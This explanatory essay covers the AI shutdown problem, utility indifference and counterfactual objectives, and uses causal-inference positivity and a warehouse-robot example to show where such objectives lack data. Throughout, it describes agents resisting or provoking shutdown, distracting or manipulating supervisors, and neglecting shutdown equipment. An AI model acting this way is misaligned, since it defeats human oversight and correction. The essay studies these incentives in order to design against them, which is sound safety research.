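# AI objectives built on counterfactual human behaviour, and the problem of missing data support

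## Stop buttons, counterfactuals and what data can support

Some proposals for keeping an artificial agent under human control score the agent by what would happen if people behaved differently. For instance, the agent might earn credit for how well its work would go if nobody wanted to switch it off. Claims about what would have happened if some event or choice had been different are called counterfactuals. Medicine and the social sciences have used them for decades, and statisticians have worked out when data can settle them. One requirement is that every option being compared has some chance of occurring in every kind of case. Where people always react the same way, there are no data on what happens when they react differently, so an objective that depends on that outcome has to rely on a guess.

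Many of these proposals address the stop-button problem, also called the shutdown problem, which is how to design an agent that lets people stop it but doesn't provoke them into doing so.

### Why an agent would resist or provoke a stop

An agent here is any system that takes in observations and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it has observed. Its world model gives the probabilities of each action's possible outcomes, and its utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An expected-utility maximiser multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the products and takes the action with the highest total. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article from an online reference work, writes this as choosing the action $a$ that maximises $E[U \mid a]$, the expected utility given $a$. The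 rule doesn't mention survival, but an agent whose utility counts paperclips will make fewer of them once somebody switches it off, so an action that makes a switch-off less likely scores higher, other things being equal.

A shutdown routine written into the code is enough for simple machines, but Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue in *Corrigibility* that problems start when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the routine, blocking the button or talking people out of pressing it. They call an agent corrigible if it is willing to let people correct, change or stop it, and they tried to get this behaviour from the utility function itself. In their model, the agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent observes their choice and acts again. The agent has a normal utility function if nobody presses the button, and a shutdown utility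 function, which rewards stopping, if somebody does.

Soares and colleagues prove that, for any action that slightly reduces the agent's normal utility and makes a press less likely, the agent prefers that action if the reward for shutting down is low enough. If the reward is high enough, the agent instead gives up some normal utility to make a press more likely.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* derives both results from a simple casino example. A gambler with an even chance of winning 100 dollars or 10 dollars wins 55 on average. The house offers to raise the chance of the larger prize to 75 per cent if the gambler accepts 90 dollars in place of 100. That raises the average to 70, so the gambler agrees. If the larger prize stands for uninterrupted work and the smaller one for shutdown, the agent accepts a smaller reward for its work to make people less likely to press the button.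 If the labels are swapped, it accepts a smaller reward for shutdown to make a press more likely. The second case may be worse, because an agent that cannot reach its own button could do harm on purpose so that the programmers press it.

The incentive disappears when both payoffs are equal, and utility indifference is an attempt to keep them equal by adjusting the agent's utility. Besides indifference, Soares and colleagues want the agent to shut down when someone presses the button, build only helper systems that also obey the button, and otherwise do its normal work well.

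### Observing a variable and setting it

Equal payoffs created a new problem, which pointed towards counterfactuals. In the version of utility indifference that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent ranks its first actions by the normal utility it can expect given that nobody presses the button. It treats this condition as an observation, so it counts only the futures in which the button stays unpressed. Suppose a fair coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that just watches the coin expects 5. If it instead builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, every future with an unpressed button is one with heads. The agent's score rises to 10, even though the coin is still just as likely to land tails.

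Setting the button to "unpressed" in a world model, by contrast, fixes it from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes, so the coin and the arm no longer affect it. (In causal notation, this is the operator *do*, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.) Half of the futures now contain tails whether or not the arm exists, so the score is back at 5 and the arm is a waste of material. The result is an imposed counterfactual. Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might solve the coin problem but left the details to later work. Arbital credits Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor with proposing to apply *do* to the button, and adds a suspicion that such an agent would misjudge the actual world, where the button does depend on other things.

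The pseudonymous writer tailcalled (2021), in *Stop button*, moved the intervention from the button to the people. Let $V$ be whatever utility function the designers started with, and let $B$ stand for the event that the button goes down and the AI shuts off. A subscript $s$ marks the value a quantity would take if a human tried to press the button, and $f$ the value it would take if no human tried. The agent then maximises

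$$U = B_s + V_f.$$

The agent should stop if people try to stop it and otherwise do its job. It gains nothing by charming or frightening its supervisors, because each term in the formula fixes whether they want it to stop, whatever the agent does. Locking the button away lowers $B_s$. If the agent presses the button itself, it lowers $V_f$, because the work then ends in a world where nobody wanted it to end.

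To compute the two terms, a designer needs a world model with an identifiable part that represents whether a human wants to press the button. The simulation holds this part at the chosen value, overriding what the model would have produced. tailcalled pictured a physics model joined to a separate, replaceable model of people, and saw a risk that the replacement people could act outside the normal range of human behaviour. In the post, the concern is mainly that they would reach for the button in strange ways. The $V_f$ term probably has a worse version of this problem. It requires simulating people who make no attempt to stop the AI, even in situations where real people always would. A simulator will return a value for those situations, but there may be no observations to support it.

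### What it takes to estimate a counterfactual

The standard vocabulary comes from the study of medical treatments. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) describes a patient named Zeus who receives a new heart and dies within five days, but who would have lived without it. Here $A$ is the option a case receives and $Y$ is its outcome. The potential outcome $Y^a$ is the outcome the case would have under option $a$, so Zeus has one potential outcome with the transplant and another without. We can observe only the potential outcome for the option a case received. This is usually called the fundamental problem of causal inference (Bulbulia, 2024, *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*).

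Statisticians therefore mostly settle for averages. A typical estimand (the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate) is $E[Y^a]$, the mean outcome if everybody received option $a$. Averages can hide individual effects. In Zeus's family of twenty, ten would die if everyone had a transplant and ten would die if no one did, so the average effect is zero, even though the transplant would change whether twelve of them live or die. Estimating even the average from ordinary records requires three conditions.

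Consistency requires that a case which received option $a$ shows the outcome $Y^a$. This sounds like a tautology, and tailcalled used much the same idea when telling a critic that setting people's wish to the value it already has changes nothing. But the condition is harder to meet when the option is vague. Hernán and Robins imagine Zeus gaining 20 kilograms in two parallel worlds, by exercising less in one and by eating more in the other. Only the first Zeus dies of a heart attack before fifty, so "gaining 20 kilograms" does not pick out a single potential outcome. "Nobody tries to stop the AI" is vague in the same way, because the supervisors may be content, misinformed or absent, and the outcome could differ in each case.

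Exchangeability, the absence of unmeasured common causes, requires that among cases with the same recorded features $L$, nothing else influences both the option a case receives and its outcome. Suppose doctors prefer to give heart transplants to non-smokers and nobody has recorded who smokes. Transplant patients would then tend to outlive the others even if the operation did nothing. We cannot prove from the records that exchangeability holds, because we would need to know how cases would have turned out under the options they did not receive.

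Positivity, or overlap, is the condition that every option under comparison has a chance above zero in every kind of case:

$$\Pr[A=a \mid L=l] > 0 \quad \text{for every } l \text{ that occurs in the population.}$$

Hernán and Robins give the example of doctors who transplant a heart into every patient in critical condition. No critical patient goes without, so the records contain nothing about how critical patients fare without a transplant. The formula for the average shows where the calculation breaks:

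$$E[Y^a] = \sum_l E[Y \mid A=a, L=l]\,\Pr[L=l].$$

An analyst sorts the cases into kinds, finds the average outcome among the cases of each kind that received option $a$, and weights each average by how common that kind is. If the data include no untreated critical patients, the average outcome for that group is undefined.

Positivity matters only for the features that the analysis needs to rule out common causes, so nobody has to check it for eye colour, for example. Each added feature makes a hidden common cause less likely, but it also makes positivity harder to meet, because it splits the records into smaller groups, some of which may lack one of the options.

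### Two kinds of empty cell

Data support consists of the situations and options that the records contain. Gaps in it can have different causes. Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Core concepts in pharmacoepidemiology*, mention small samples and contraindications, the medical reasons that rule out a drug for some patients. A contraindication typically produces a structural violation of positivity, meaning that the option cannot occur in that kind of case, however much data anyone collects. A small sample produces a practical violation, meaning that the option can occur but is rare or absent in the data at hand.

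The line between structural gaps and chance gaps in data is not entirely sharp. Doctors occasionally give penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it, so the probability is above zero, but Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, still count the case as structural. They also show that it is hard to tell from an empty cell why it is empty. In their illustrative table of 246 people in four groups, all 15 people in the smallest group received the treatment. This could happen because people of that kind can never go untreated. It could also happen if one in a hundred of them goes untreated, since a sample of 15 would miss such a person about 86% of the time. Bulbulia points out that positivity is the only one of the three conditions that an analyst can check against data. The check can find an empty cell, but the analyst needs background knowledge to judge whether more data would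 fill it.

For a practical violation, more data may help, at least when the recorded features are few and take few values. The other option is extrapolation, which means using a model to predict outcomes outside the data support. Extrapolation is only as good as the model's assumptions, and flexible machine learning still needs assumptions. Zivich and colleagues tried a random forest, an algorithm that averages many decision trees, on their table. When every final branch had to contain at least ten people, the forest gave usable probabilities. With a minimum of five, it could give a probability of zero, and the estimate failed because it required dividing by zero. Both runs used the same data, so whether the forest filled the gap depended on a setting the analyst chose.

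### A warehouse robot

In a constructed example, a warehouse robot has a log of 1,000 days, each with a value between 0 and 1. Supervisors tried to stop the robot on 90 of the 900 ordinary days and left it alone on the other 810. On the remaining 100 days there was a visible chemical spill, and they tried to stop the robot every time. Every attempt in the log succeeded, and the cell for spill days without an attempt is empty.

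| Kind of day | Supervisors tried to stop the robot | Nobody tried to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (900 days) | 90 days, each worth 0.1 | 810 days, worth 0.8 on average |
| Chemical spill (100 days) | 100 days, each worth 0.1 | no days |

In the terms used for Zeus, the option $A$ is whether anybody tries to stop the robot, the feature $L$ is whether there is a spill, and the outcome $Y$ is the value of the day. If the robot has tailcalled's objective, the log supports the $B_s$ term tolerably well, since it contains attempts to stop the robot on both spill days and ordinary days. The $V_f$ term requires the value of a day on which nobody tries to stop the robot, again for both kinds of day. The log has 810 examples for ordinary days but none for spill days, when the robot has to choose between carrying on past the chemical and keeping clear of it.

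The log alone is not enough to determine which kind of violation this is. If supervisors always obey a firm rule to stop the robot at every spill, the violation is structural. If they stop it nearly every time, a longer log might contain a few exceptions, but these would need careful handling. A supervisor who leaves the robot running beside a spill may know that the liquid is only water. The harmlessness of the liquid would then be an unmeasured common cause of the supervisor's inaction and the good day that followed.

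The robot's software can set the supervisors' wish to "leave it running" on a simulated spill day. This keeps the robot from gaining by manipulating the real supervisors, but it adds no entry to the log. The simulated day's value might be 0.8 if the world model treats it like any ordinary day, or near 0 if the model has the robot track the chemical through every aisle. Every value from 0 to 1 fits all 1,000 days perfectly, and a statistician would report that range as bounds.

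## What theory proves when one option never occurs

No supervisor in the warehouse log ever left the robot running beside a spill. A short proof shows that no method can recover the missing value from the other 900 days of data.

### The undefined term in each formula

Write $Y^f$ for the value a day would have if nobody tried to stop the robot. Standardisation, the usual name for the averaging formula that broke down for the critical heart patients, gives

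$$E[Y^f] = 0.9 \times E[Y \mid \text{no attempt, ordinary}] + 0.1 \times E[Y \mid \text{no attempt, spill}].$$

The first product is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The second contains an average over no days at all, so it has no value.

The other standard method is inverse probability weighting. It takes only the cases that received the option and counts each one more than once, so that it also stands in for similar cases that did not. The weight is 1 divided by the propensity score, which is the probability of receiving the option given the features of the case:

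$$E[Y^f] = E\left[\frac{I(A=f)\,Y}{\Pr[A=f \mid L]}\right].$$

Here $A=f$ means that nobody tried to stop the robot, and $I(A=f)$ is 1 on those days and 0 otherwise. The propensity score on ordinary days is 0.9, so each of the 810 uninterrupted days has a weight of about 1.11, and together they represent all 900 ordinary days. *Causal Inference* proves that the two formulas agree under positivity, because the propensity score cancels against the share of cases that received the option. On spill days that share is zero, so the numerator and denominator are both zero and cannot be cancelled.

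Software may hide the problem by filling the empty cell without a warning. A program that adds up only the uninterrupted days never has to divide by zero. If it divides the weighted total by 1,000 days, it returns 0.72, which amounts to assuming that an uninterrupted spill day is worth nothing. The Hájek estimator, which *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (Lu and Basu, 2024) uses for a related problem, divides by the sum of the weights instead and returns 0.80, which amounts to assuming that a spill makes no difference.

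### Two worlds with the same log

A quantity is identifiable under a set of assumptions if those assumptions and the distribution of the observed data allow only one value for it. To prove that a quantity is not identifiable, one can describe two worlds that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same distribution of observed data, but in which the quantity has different values. *Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2024) sets out this method for causal graphs, which are diagrams that show which variables affect others.

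In the first world, if the robot keeps going when it meets a spill, it drives through the chemical and spreads it down every aisle, so the day is worth 0. In the second world, it steers around the puddle and finishes its work, so the day is worth 1. Everything else is the same. In both worlds, supervisors try to stop the robot at every spill and always succeed, and ordinary days go equally well.

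The average value of a day without an attempt is 0.72 in the first world and 0.82 in the second. But both worlds produce the same logs with the same probabilities, however many days the logs cover, so the logs cannot determine which average is correct. Consistency and exchangeability hold in both worlds, so this failure is due only to the violation of positivity.

Any method that turns a log into a single number returns the same number in both worlds, so it is wrong by 0.05 or more in at least one of them. For the spill day alone, the error is at least 0.5. Starting from prior beliefs doesn't help either, because each log entry is equally probable in both worlds. An analyst who thinks the second world is three times as likely as the first will still think so after reading the log.

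### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski proposed in 1990 that analysts report the whole range of answers that the data allow. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) derives his bounds by splitting the average according to what actually happened. With $A=s$ for days on which somebody tried to stop the robot,

$$E[Y^f] = E[Y^f \mid A=f]\Pr[A=f] + E[Y^f \mid A=s]\Pr[A=s].$$

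The log gives every quantity except $E[Y^f \mid A=s]$, the average value the interrupted days would have had without the interruption. Manski replaces this unknown with its lowest and highest possible values. For the robot, the known part is 0.81 × 0.8 = 0.648. The remaining 19% of days could be worth anything from 0 to 1, so the overall average lies between 0.648 and 0.838. This calculation requires neither positivity nor exchangeability.

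Exchangeability narrows the range. If the 90 interrupted ordinary days were otherwise like the 810 uninterrupted ones, they too would have been worth 0.8 on average. Only the spill days are then unknown:

$$E[Y^f] = 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times x, \qquad 0 \le x \le 1.$$

The average lies between 0.72 and 0.82, and the width of that range, 0.10, equals the share of spill days. In *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025) prove the general result for comparisons of two options. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and exchangeability holds, the bounds on the average effect are exactly as wide as the share of the population that lacks one of the options.

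Manski's original bounds on an effect always include zero, so they can't establish its sign. For the robot, they put the average gain from leaving it alone between −0.181 and 0.819. Assuming exchangeability narrows this range to between 0.62 and 0.72, so leaving the robot alone is better on average, whatever happens at spills.

On a spill day, though, the gain could be anything from −0.1 to 0.9. An analyst reporting on the warehouse as a whole can accept a range 0.1 wide, but a robot deciding how to act beside a puddle faces the full range. It could act on the lower end, but that has its own drawbacks. The bounds also depend on the scale of the utility function. If a day's utility could reach 1,000 instead of 1, the same 100 spill days would leave a range 100 wide for the whole warehouse, and if utility had no ceiling, the gain would have no upper bound.

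### When the option is merely rare

Suppose two of the 100 spill days had passed without an attempt to stop the robot. The propensity score for those days would be 0.02, and each would have a weight of 50. Every term in both formulas would then have a value, and if exchangeability holds, the estimate would be 0.72 plus a tenth of the average of the two days.

Those two days alone determine the part of the estimate that the bounds left open. If one of them had been worth 1 instead of 0, the estimate for the whole warehouse would be 0.05 higher, whereas the same change to an ordinary day would raise it by about 0.001. Lu and Basu prove that the smallest variance the usual class of estimators can reach in large samples grows without limit as such probabilities approach zero. They therefore treat people who could never have entered a study separately from people who were merely unlikely to. The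 average effect is not identifiable for the first group, but it is for the second, although the estimate is very noisy.

As a middle course, the analyst can use the bounds of Susmann and colleagues, which treat any option with a probability below a chosen threshold as if it had never occurred. A threshold of 0.05 would discard the two lucky days and restore the range from 0.72 to 0.82. A higher threshold widens the range but makes the estimates of its endpoints steadier.

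### Overlap in long histories

The warehouse log has one feature with two values, but a capable agent would have camera footage, messages and a record of every earlier attempt to stop it. An objective like tailcalled's would be evaluated given all of that information. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows how restrictive the overlap assumption becomes as the number of features grows.

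They studied strict overlap, which requires the propensity score $e(X)$ to stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1:

$$\eta \le e(X) \le 1-\eta \quad \text{for some } \eta \text{ between 0 and 0.5}.$$

Flexible estimators need this stronger condition for their usual guarantees of accuracy. Even a small $\eta$ restricts how far the cases that received an option can differ from those that did not. Suppose that half the cases received each option, that $\eta$ is 0.1, and that the features are independent within each group with a standard deviation of 1. The inequality that D'Amour and colleagues prove then limits the average difference between the two groups' feature means to about $2.67/\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the number of features. This is 0.27 standard deviations with 100 features and 0.027 with 10,000. The limit need not shrink this way when features are strongly correlated, because they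 carry much the same information.

Another of their results is easier to apply to a stop button. Under strict overlap, no rule that guesses from the features which option a case received can be right more than a fraction $1-\eta$ of the time. If an agent can predict correctly 99 times in 100 whether its supervisors will try to stop it, $\eta$ is at most 0.01, and some histories carry weights of about 100 or more. Trimming, which means dropping the cases where one option never or almost never occurs, would then remove most of the data. An analyst who keeps only cases where both options had at least a 10% chance can keep at most a tenth of them.

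This is a problem for objectives that must condition on detailed histories to rule out hidden common causes. An agent that understands its supervisors well will find few histories in which they might have chosen either option. More data of the same kind won't change this, because the result is about the population and applies at any sample size.

Even when strict overlap fails, plain positivity can still hold, although the data needed may be enormous. And if people's attempts to stop the agent depend on only a few features, overlap in those features is enough. This exception does not help with the robot, because its supervisors respond only to the spill, and overlap fails for that feature.

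Observing every option is harder when decisions are repeated over time. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, considers a trial that assigns a treatment at random at each of ten time points. There are 1,024 possible sequences, and the trial would need nearly 12,000 patients to bring the chance of missing any of them below 1%. This calculation assumes perfect randomisation, which an ordinary log of supervisors' decisions doesn't have.

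### Shifting a probability without forcing it

Kennedy's response was to estimate something else. A stochastic intervention is a hypothetical change that shifts the probability of an option without forcing it. In his version, the incremental propensity score intervention, the analyst multiplies the odds of receiving the option by a chosen number $\delta$. A propensity score of $\pi$ becomes

$$q = \frac{\delta\pi}{\delta\pi + 1 - \pi}.$$

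With $\delta = 1.5$, a patient with a 50% chance of treatment would have a 60% chance, and one with a 5% chance would have about 7.3%. Probabilities of 0 and 1 do not change. The intervention therefore never requires an outcome from an empty cell, and Kennedy proves that its average effect is identifiable from consistency and exchangeability alone.

The average logged day in the warehouse is worth 0.667. Doubling the odds that supervisors leave the robot alone raises the probability that they do so on ordinary days from 0.9 to about 0.947 and leaves spill days unchanged, so the average rises to about 0.697. As $\delta$ grows without limit, the average approaches 0.73, the value of a policy under which supervisors never interrupt the robot on ordinary days and still always interrupt it on spill days.

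The value 0.73 happens to fall inside the bounds on $E[Y^f]$, but it doesn't estimate that quantity and contains no information about an uninterrupted spill day. Kennedy acknowledges this tradeoff, calling these effects "more descriptive than prescriptive", meaning that they show how outcomes would vary with gradual changes in treatment but are less useful for recommending the best treatment.

Making a plan random does not by itself remove the need for positivity. A plan to leave the robot running at half of all spills is also a stochastic intervention, but it still requires data on spills where the robot was left running, and there are none. Zivich and colleagues state the general condition that an option must be possible in every kind of case where the plan gives it a nonzero probability. They also point out that if positivity failed in every kind of case, these alternatives would recover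 only the average already observed. For example, if supervisors followed a firm rule on ordinary days too, no value of $\delta$ would change the result.

### Would a good causal model fill the gap?

One could object that this applies to a statistician who has only a table of data, while a capable agent knows much more. It knows how wheels, floors and solvents behave, so it can work out what would happen if it carried on beside a spill, even if nobody has ever let it do so, just as engineers calculate the load on a bridge before anyone builds it.

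The objection is correct that an accurate model of the mechanism gives the right answer even without overlap. But it is hard to know whether the model is accurate for the empty cell, and some of what people call causal models don't help with that.

A causal graph alone is not enough to identify an effect when one option never occurs. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (2024) shows that without any positivity condition, an effect is not identifiable whenever the graph has a directed path from the treatment to the outcome, which is the usual case. Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for turning statements about interventions into statements about observations, has the same limitation. *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (2022) cites a proof that the rules remain valid under a relaxed form of positivity, in which each treatment need only be possible given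 its observed direct causes. The robot does not meet even this condition, because the spill is a direct cause of the attempt to stop it. *Notes on Forré's Notion of Conditional Independence and Causal Calculus* (2026) explains that with continuous variables, a formula can hold for almost all values and still fail at a particular one. This matters when an agent needs an answer about one exact situation.

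A richer model also contains the function that maps a situation to its outcome, and the agent has to learn this function. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) repeats the two-worlds point that two models can agree on everything observed but have different causal functions outside the data support. Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023) argue in *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate* that even knowing the exact form of the relationship inside the support would reveal nothing about its form outside. Extending the fitted curve means assuming with certainty that the relationship doesn't change at the edge of the support.

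Extrapolation therefore needs an additional assumption, and probably the most natural is that the mechanism is stable. Under that assumption, engineers could pour the chemical onto the floor of an empty test hall, leave the robot running and apply the result to the warehouse. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, analyse the same step for medical trials. It requires that people with the same recorded features would have the same average outcome under a given treatment inside and outside the trial, an assumption they call "strong and untestable". Such an assumption is easy to believe for the robot's wheels, since friction is the same in both buildings, but harder to believe for the people. Supervisors who see a spill and have no wish to stop the robot may also neglect to warn their colleagues or clean the floor,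 and a test in an empty hall does not include that behaviour.

Another option is to assume smoothness, meaning that similar situations have similar outcomes. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, use a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the average outcome $\mu$ can change with the distance $d$ between two situations:

$$|\mu(x_1)-\mu(x_2)| \le L\,d(x_1,x_2).$$

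Suppose the log recorded spills in litres, and supervisors sometimes ignored spills of up to one litre but never larger ones. If an uninterrupted day with a one-litre spill is worth 0.8 and $L$ is 0.1 per litre, a day with a three-litre spill is worth between 0.6 and 1. If $L$ is 0.4, the range is again 0 to 1. The data give only a minimum for $L$, the steepest change seen among the smaller spills. Khan and colleagues warn that the outcome may be much less smooth where there are no observations. That would happen here if the chemical reached the robot's motor at two litres. The original log records only "spill" or "no spill", so it has no slope to measure.

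Khan and colleagues also consider assumptions about the direction of an effect. If a spill never makes an uninterrupted day better, $x$ is at most 0.8 and the upper bound falls from 0.82 to 0.80. The assumption is plausible, but it too concerns days that the log doesn't contain.

Causal structure helps most when it connects the empty cell to full ones. *Addressing an extreme positivity violation* (2025) shows how measured intermediate variables can sometimes restore identification. Its main case is separating the effects of surgery from those of anaesthesia. In the warehouse, a spill might affect the robot only by making the floor slippery. If freshly mopped floors are just as slippery on some ordinary days, those days could stand in for the missing ones. But nobody can confirm from the log that slipperiness is the only route. If the spilled chemical also dissolved tyres, the log entries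 would be the same, because the supervisors always intervene before anyone finds out.

Testing the model on held-out data doesn't solve this problem, because the cell is empty in both the part of the log used to fit the model and the part used to test it.

Evidence therefore has to come from outside the log. For medical studies, Zivich and colleagues suggest building the missing part from sources such as drug-metabolism studies, animal experiments and expert panels, and reporting a range when these sources give only limits. If separate safety tests showed that an uninterrupted spill day in the warehouse is worth at most 0.3, the average would lie between 0.72 and 0.75. This narrower range would be only as trustworthy as the tests and the assumption that they apply to the warehouse.

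## Proofs about compensating an agent for being stopped

When supervisors stop the warehouse robot, it loses whatever the rest of the day would have been worth. Utility indifference compensates the robot by that amount, so that it has no reason to resist. The proofs that this works are short, but they assume the amount is known. It depends on the value of carrying on, which nobody can observe once the robot has been interrupted.

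### Armstrong's detonator

The method goes back to Stuart Armstrong's report *Utility indifference* (2010). Armstrong imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of betrayal. Normally the AI would take control of the explosives or the person before betraying anyone. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as a successful betrayal, taking control would only complicate its plan, so it would probably leave the explosives alone.

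In Armstrong's construction, a random event $X$ very probably sets off the explosives if its outcome is 1. Take all the possible worlds that share one history up to $X$. Call those with outcome 1 $E_1$ and those with outcome 0 $E_0$, and write $U(E_1)$ and $U(E_0)$ for the average utility in each group. The AI keeps its old utility $u$ in $E_0$, but in every world $\omega$ in $E_1$ it receives

$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - U(E_1) + U(E_0).$$

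The correction replaces what the AI would get on average after outcome 1 with what it would get on average after outcome 0. Armstrong proves that the probability of outcome 1 then has no effect on the AI's decisions before $X$. The method's main attraction is that designers can make this change without understanding $u$.

$U(E_0)$ is an average over worlds in which the outcome is 0, so outcome 0 must be possible. Armstrong noted that if the AI worked out beforehand that it was impossible, the correction would involve dividing zero by zero. He therefore recommended a quantum measurement, or possibly a coin toss in a chaotic environment. The requirement that outcome 0 be possible is a positivity condition, although Armstrong didn't use the term.

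### How large the payment must be

Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, replaced the random event with a button that people press. Their theorems about shutdown rewards that are too low or too high also give thresholds, which a small example can show.

Suppose the robot's default action is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and somebody presses it half the time. Distracting the supervisors reduces that value to 9 and lowers the chance of a press to 0.3. If the shutdown reward is $c$, the default action scores $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5c$ and distraction scores $0.7 \times 9 + 0.3c$, so the robot distracts people whenever $c$ is below 6.5. Provoking the supervisors also reduces the value to 9 but raises the chance of a press to 0.7. That scores $0.3 \times 9 + 0.7c$, which is higher than the default score when $c$ is above 11.5. If $c$ is between 6.5 and 11.5, the robot takes the default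 action.

If each kind of manipulation lowers the agent's utility by only 0.1, the safe range shrinks to between 9.65 and 10.15. As this loss approaches zero, the only safe reward is exactly 10, the value of the default action without a press. Soares and colleagues note that the smaller the loss, the closer the reward must be to this value. A capable agent could probably manipulate people with only a small loss, so its designers would have little room for error.

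A fixed reward doesn't stay correct for long either. An agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery has more to lose from a press than before. The payment therefore has to depend on what the agent has done. With $U_N$ for the normal utility function, $U_S$ for the shutdown one and $a$ for the agent's first action, Soares and colleagues define

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a) & \text{if somebody presses it,} \end{cases}$$

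$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a].$$

The first term of $f$ is a bonus equal to the normal utility the agent would expect if the button were not pressed. The second cancels the utility it expects from shutting down. Expected utility is then the same whether or not the button is pressed, so the expected score of an action is $E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a]$, which doesn't depend on the probability of a press. The agent therefore won't give up any normal utility merely to change that probability.

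### When almost every day ends in a press

The remaining expectation is a ratio:

$$E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] = \frac{E[U_N \times I(\text{no press}); a]}{\Pr[\text{no press}; a]}.$$

As before, $I$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If an action makes a press certain, the numerator and denominator are both zero and the action has no score. If the software replaces the missing score with 0, the robot avoids actions that make a press certain, and if it uses 0.9, the robot may prefer them. When Carey and Everitt (2023) prove their own result about utility indifference in *Human Control*, they state the missing requirement that each possible instruction must have a probability above zero under every policy.

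A 0.01 chance of being allowed to continue is enough to define the score, but the robot can still make a bad choice. Suppose it can take a short route past a spill or a longer route through another aisle. On the short route, supervisors stop it 99 times in 100. They let it continue only when they can see that the liquid is water, and the day is then worth 1. In the other 99 cases, continuing would spread a chemical through the warehouse and make the day worth 0. On the longer route, supervisors stop the robot on 10% of days, for reasons unrelated to how well the work would go. A stopped day is worth 0.1 on either route.

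| | Past the spill | Other aisle |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no press | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Average value of an unpressed day | 1 | 0.8 |
| Payment $f(a)$ after a press | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Score under utility indifference | 1 | 0.8 |
| Average day without the payment | 0.109 | 0.73 |
| Average day with the button set to "unpressed" | 0.01 | 0.8 |

The robot goes past the spill. Its score for doing so is $0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times (0.1 + 0.9) = 1$, so 99% of the score comes from compensated days, when the compensation is calculated as if the liquid had been water. The problem is that the unpressed days are a very unusual sample of spill days, and it arises even though the robot calculates correctly and knows every probability exactly. An agent could also create such a sample on purpose, as in the example of the arm that presses the button on tails.

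If the robot has to learn the value of an unpressed day from experience, its estimate will also be noisy. A thousand trips past the spill would include about ten without a press, and after the first hundred there is a 37% chance that it has seen none. Suppose the value of unpressed days has a standard deviation of 0.3. The average of ten then has a standard error of about 0.095, compared with 0.01 for the 900 unpressed days that a thousand trips through the other aisle would provide. An analyst can report the wider margin of error, but a robot that maximises its estimate tends to choose routes whose value it has overestimated. With twenty routes that rarely go unpressed, each truly worth 0.7, the highest estimate would be around 0.88 on average, which beats the aisle worth 0.8.

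Deleting interrupted episodes from the training data doesn't help, because it amounts to the same conditioning. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example in which one action is worth 1/2 and another 1/3, ignoring discounting. The second action sometimes leads to a state in which a person always interrupts the agent. Deleting those episodes raises the action's estimated value to 2/3, so the agent switches to it and causes more interruptions. The bias can remain even when the person occasionally doesn't interrupt and the agent therefore visits every state infinitely often.

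Setting the button to "unpressed" in a causal model would give the short route its proper score of 0.01. Carey and Everitt call this variant causal indifference, and their theorem about it doesn't require every instruction to have a positive probability. This helps an agent whose causal model is correct, but the model still has to extrapolate to the 99 spills where supervisors pressed the button.

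### Equipment that only matters during shutdown

Because part of the compensation cancels the shutdown utility, the agent has no incentive to make shutdown go well. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery and could, with a little extra work, make the machines halt when somebody presses the shutdown button. They prove that the agent won't do this work, however little effort it takes and however bad the result of skipping it.

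Suppose the halt function lowers the value of an unpressed day from 0.80 to 0.79, and machines that keep running after a press give a shutdown utility of −1,000. Without the function, the compensation after a press is 0.80 + 1,000 = 1,000.80, so the agent still scores 0.80. With the function, it scores 0.79 whether or not the button is pressed. The agent therefore leaves the function out, because the compensation cancels the entire loss of 1,000.

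Carey and Everitt report that, in general, indifferent agents need not preserve equipment used only during shutdown. The robot would maintain its wheel brakes because it needs them all day, but it would have no reason to maintain an emergency cut-off. The method also gives it no reason to make sure that it receives correct instructions. To prove that utility indifference leads to obedience, Carey and Everitt have to assume that whatever the agent first does to maximise its normal utility leaves it able to obey later.

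Causal indifference does better on this point. It scores a policy once with the instruction set to "continue" and once with it set to "shut down", so a broken cut-off lowers the second score. For their theorem about it, Carey and Everitt need only assume that some obedient policy exists and that the best-scoring policies keep the human properly watchful and leave shutdown harmless.

That last condition is a strong one, since an agent that is indifferent to the instruction can still impair the operator's judgement. In one of their examples, an operator would prefer shutdown half the time, but a manipulated operator may fail to ask for it. If manipulation adds anything to the agent's normal reward, both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the operator and then obey whatever instruction they get. The operator's average utility is then −1/4, worse than if the agent had simply shut down.

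### The value of an abandoned goal

The model with one button and two actions is very simple. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, adapted compensation to agents that act over many steps and change from one reward function to another. (They also describe policy and causal counterfactuals, which make a reward depend on a substitute event that the agent cannot influence.)

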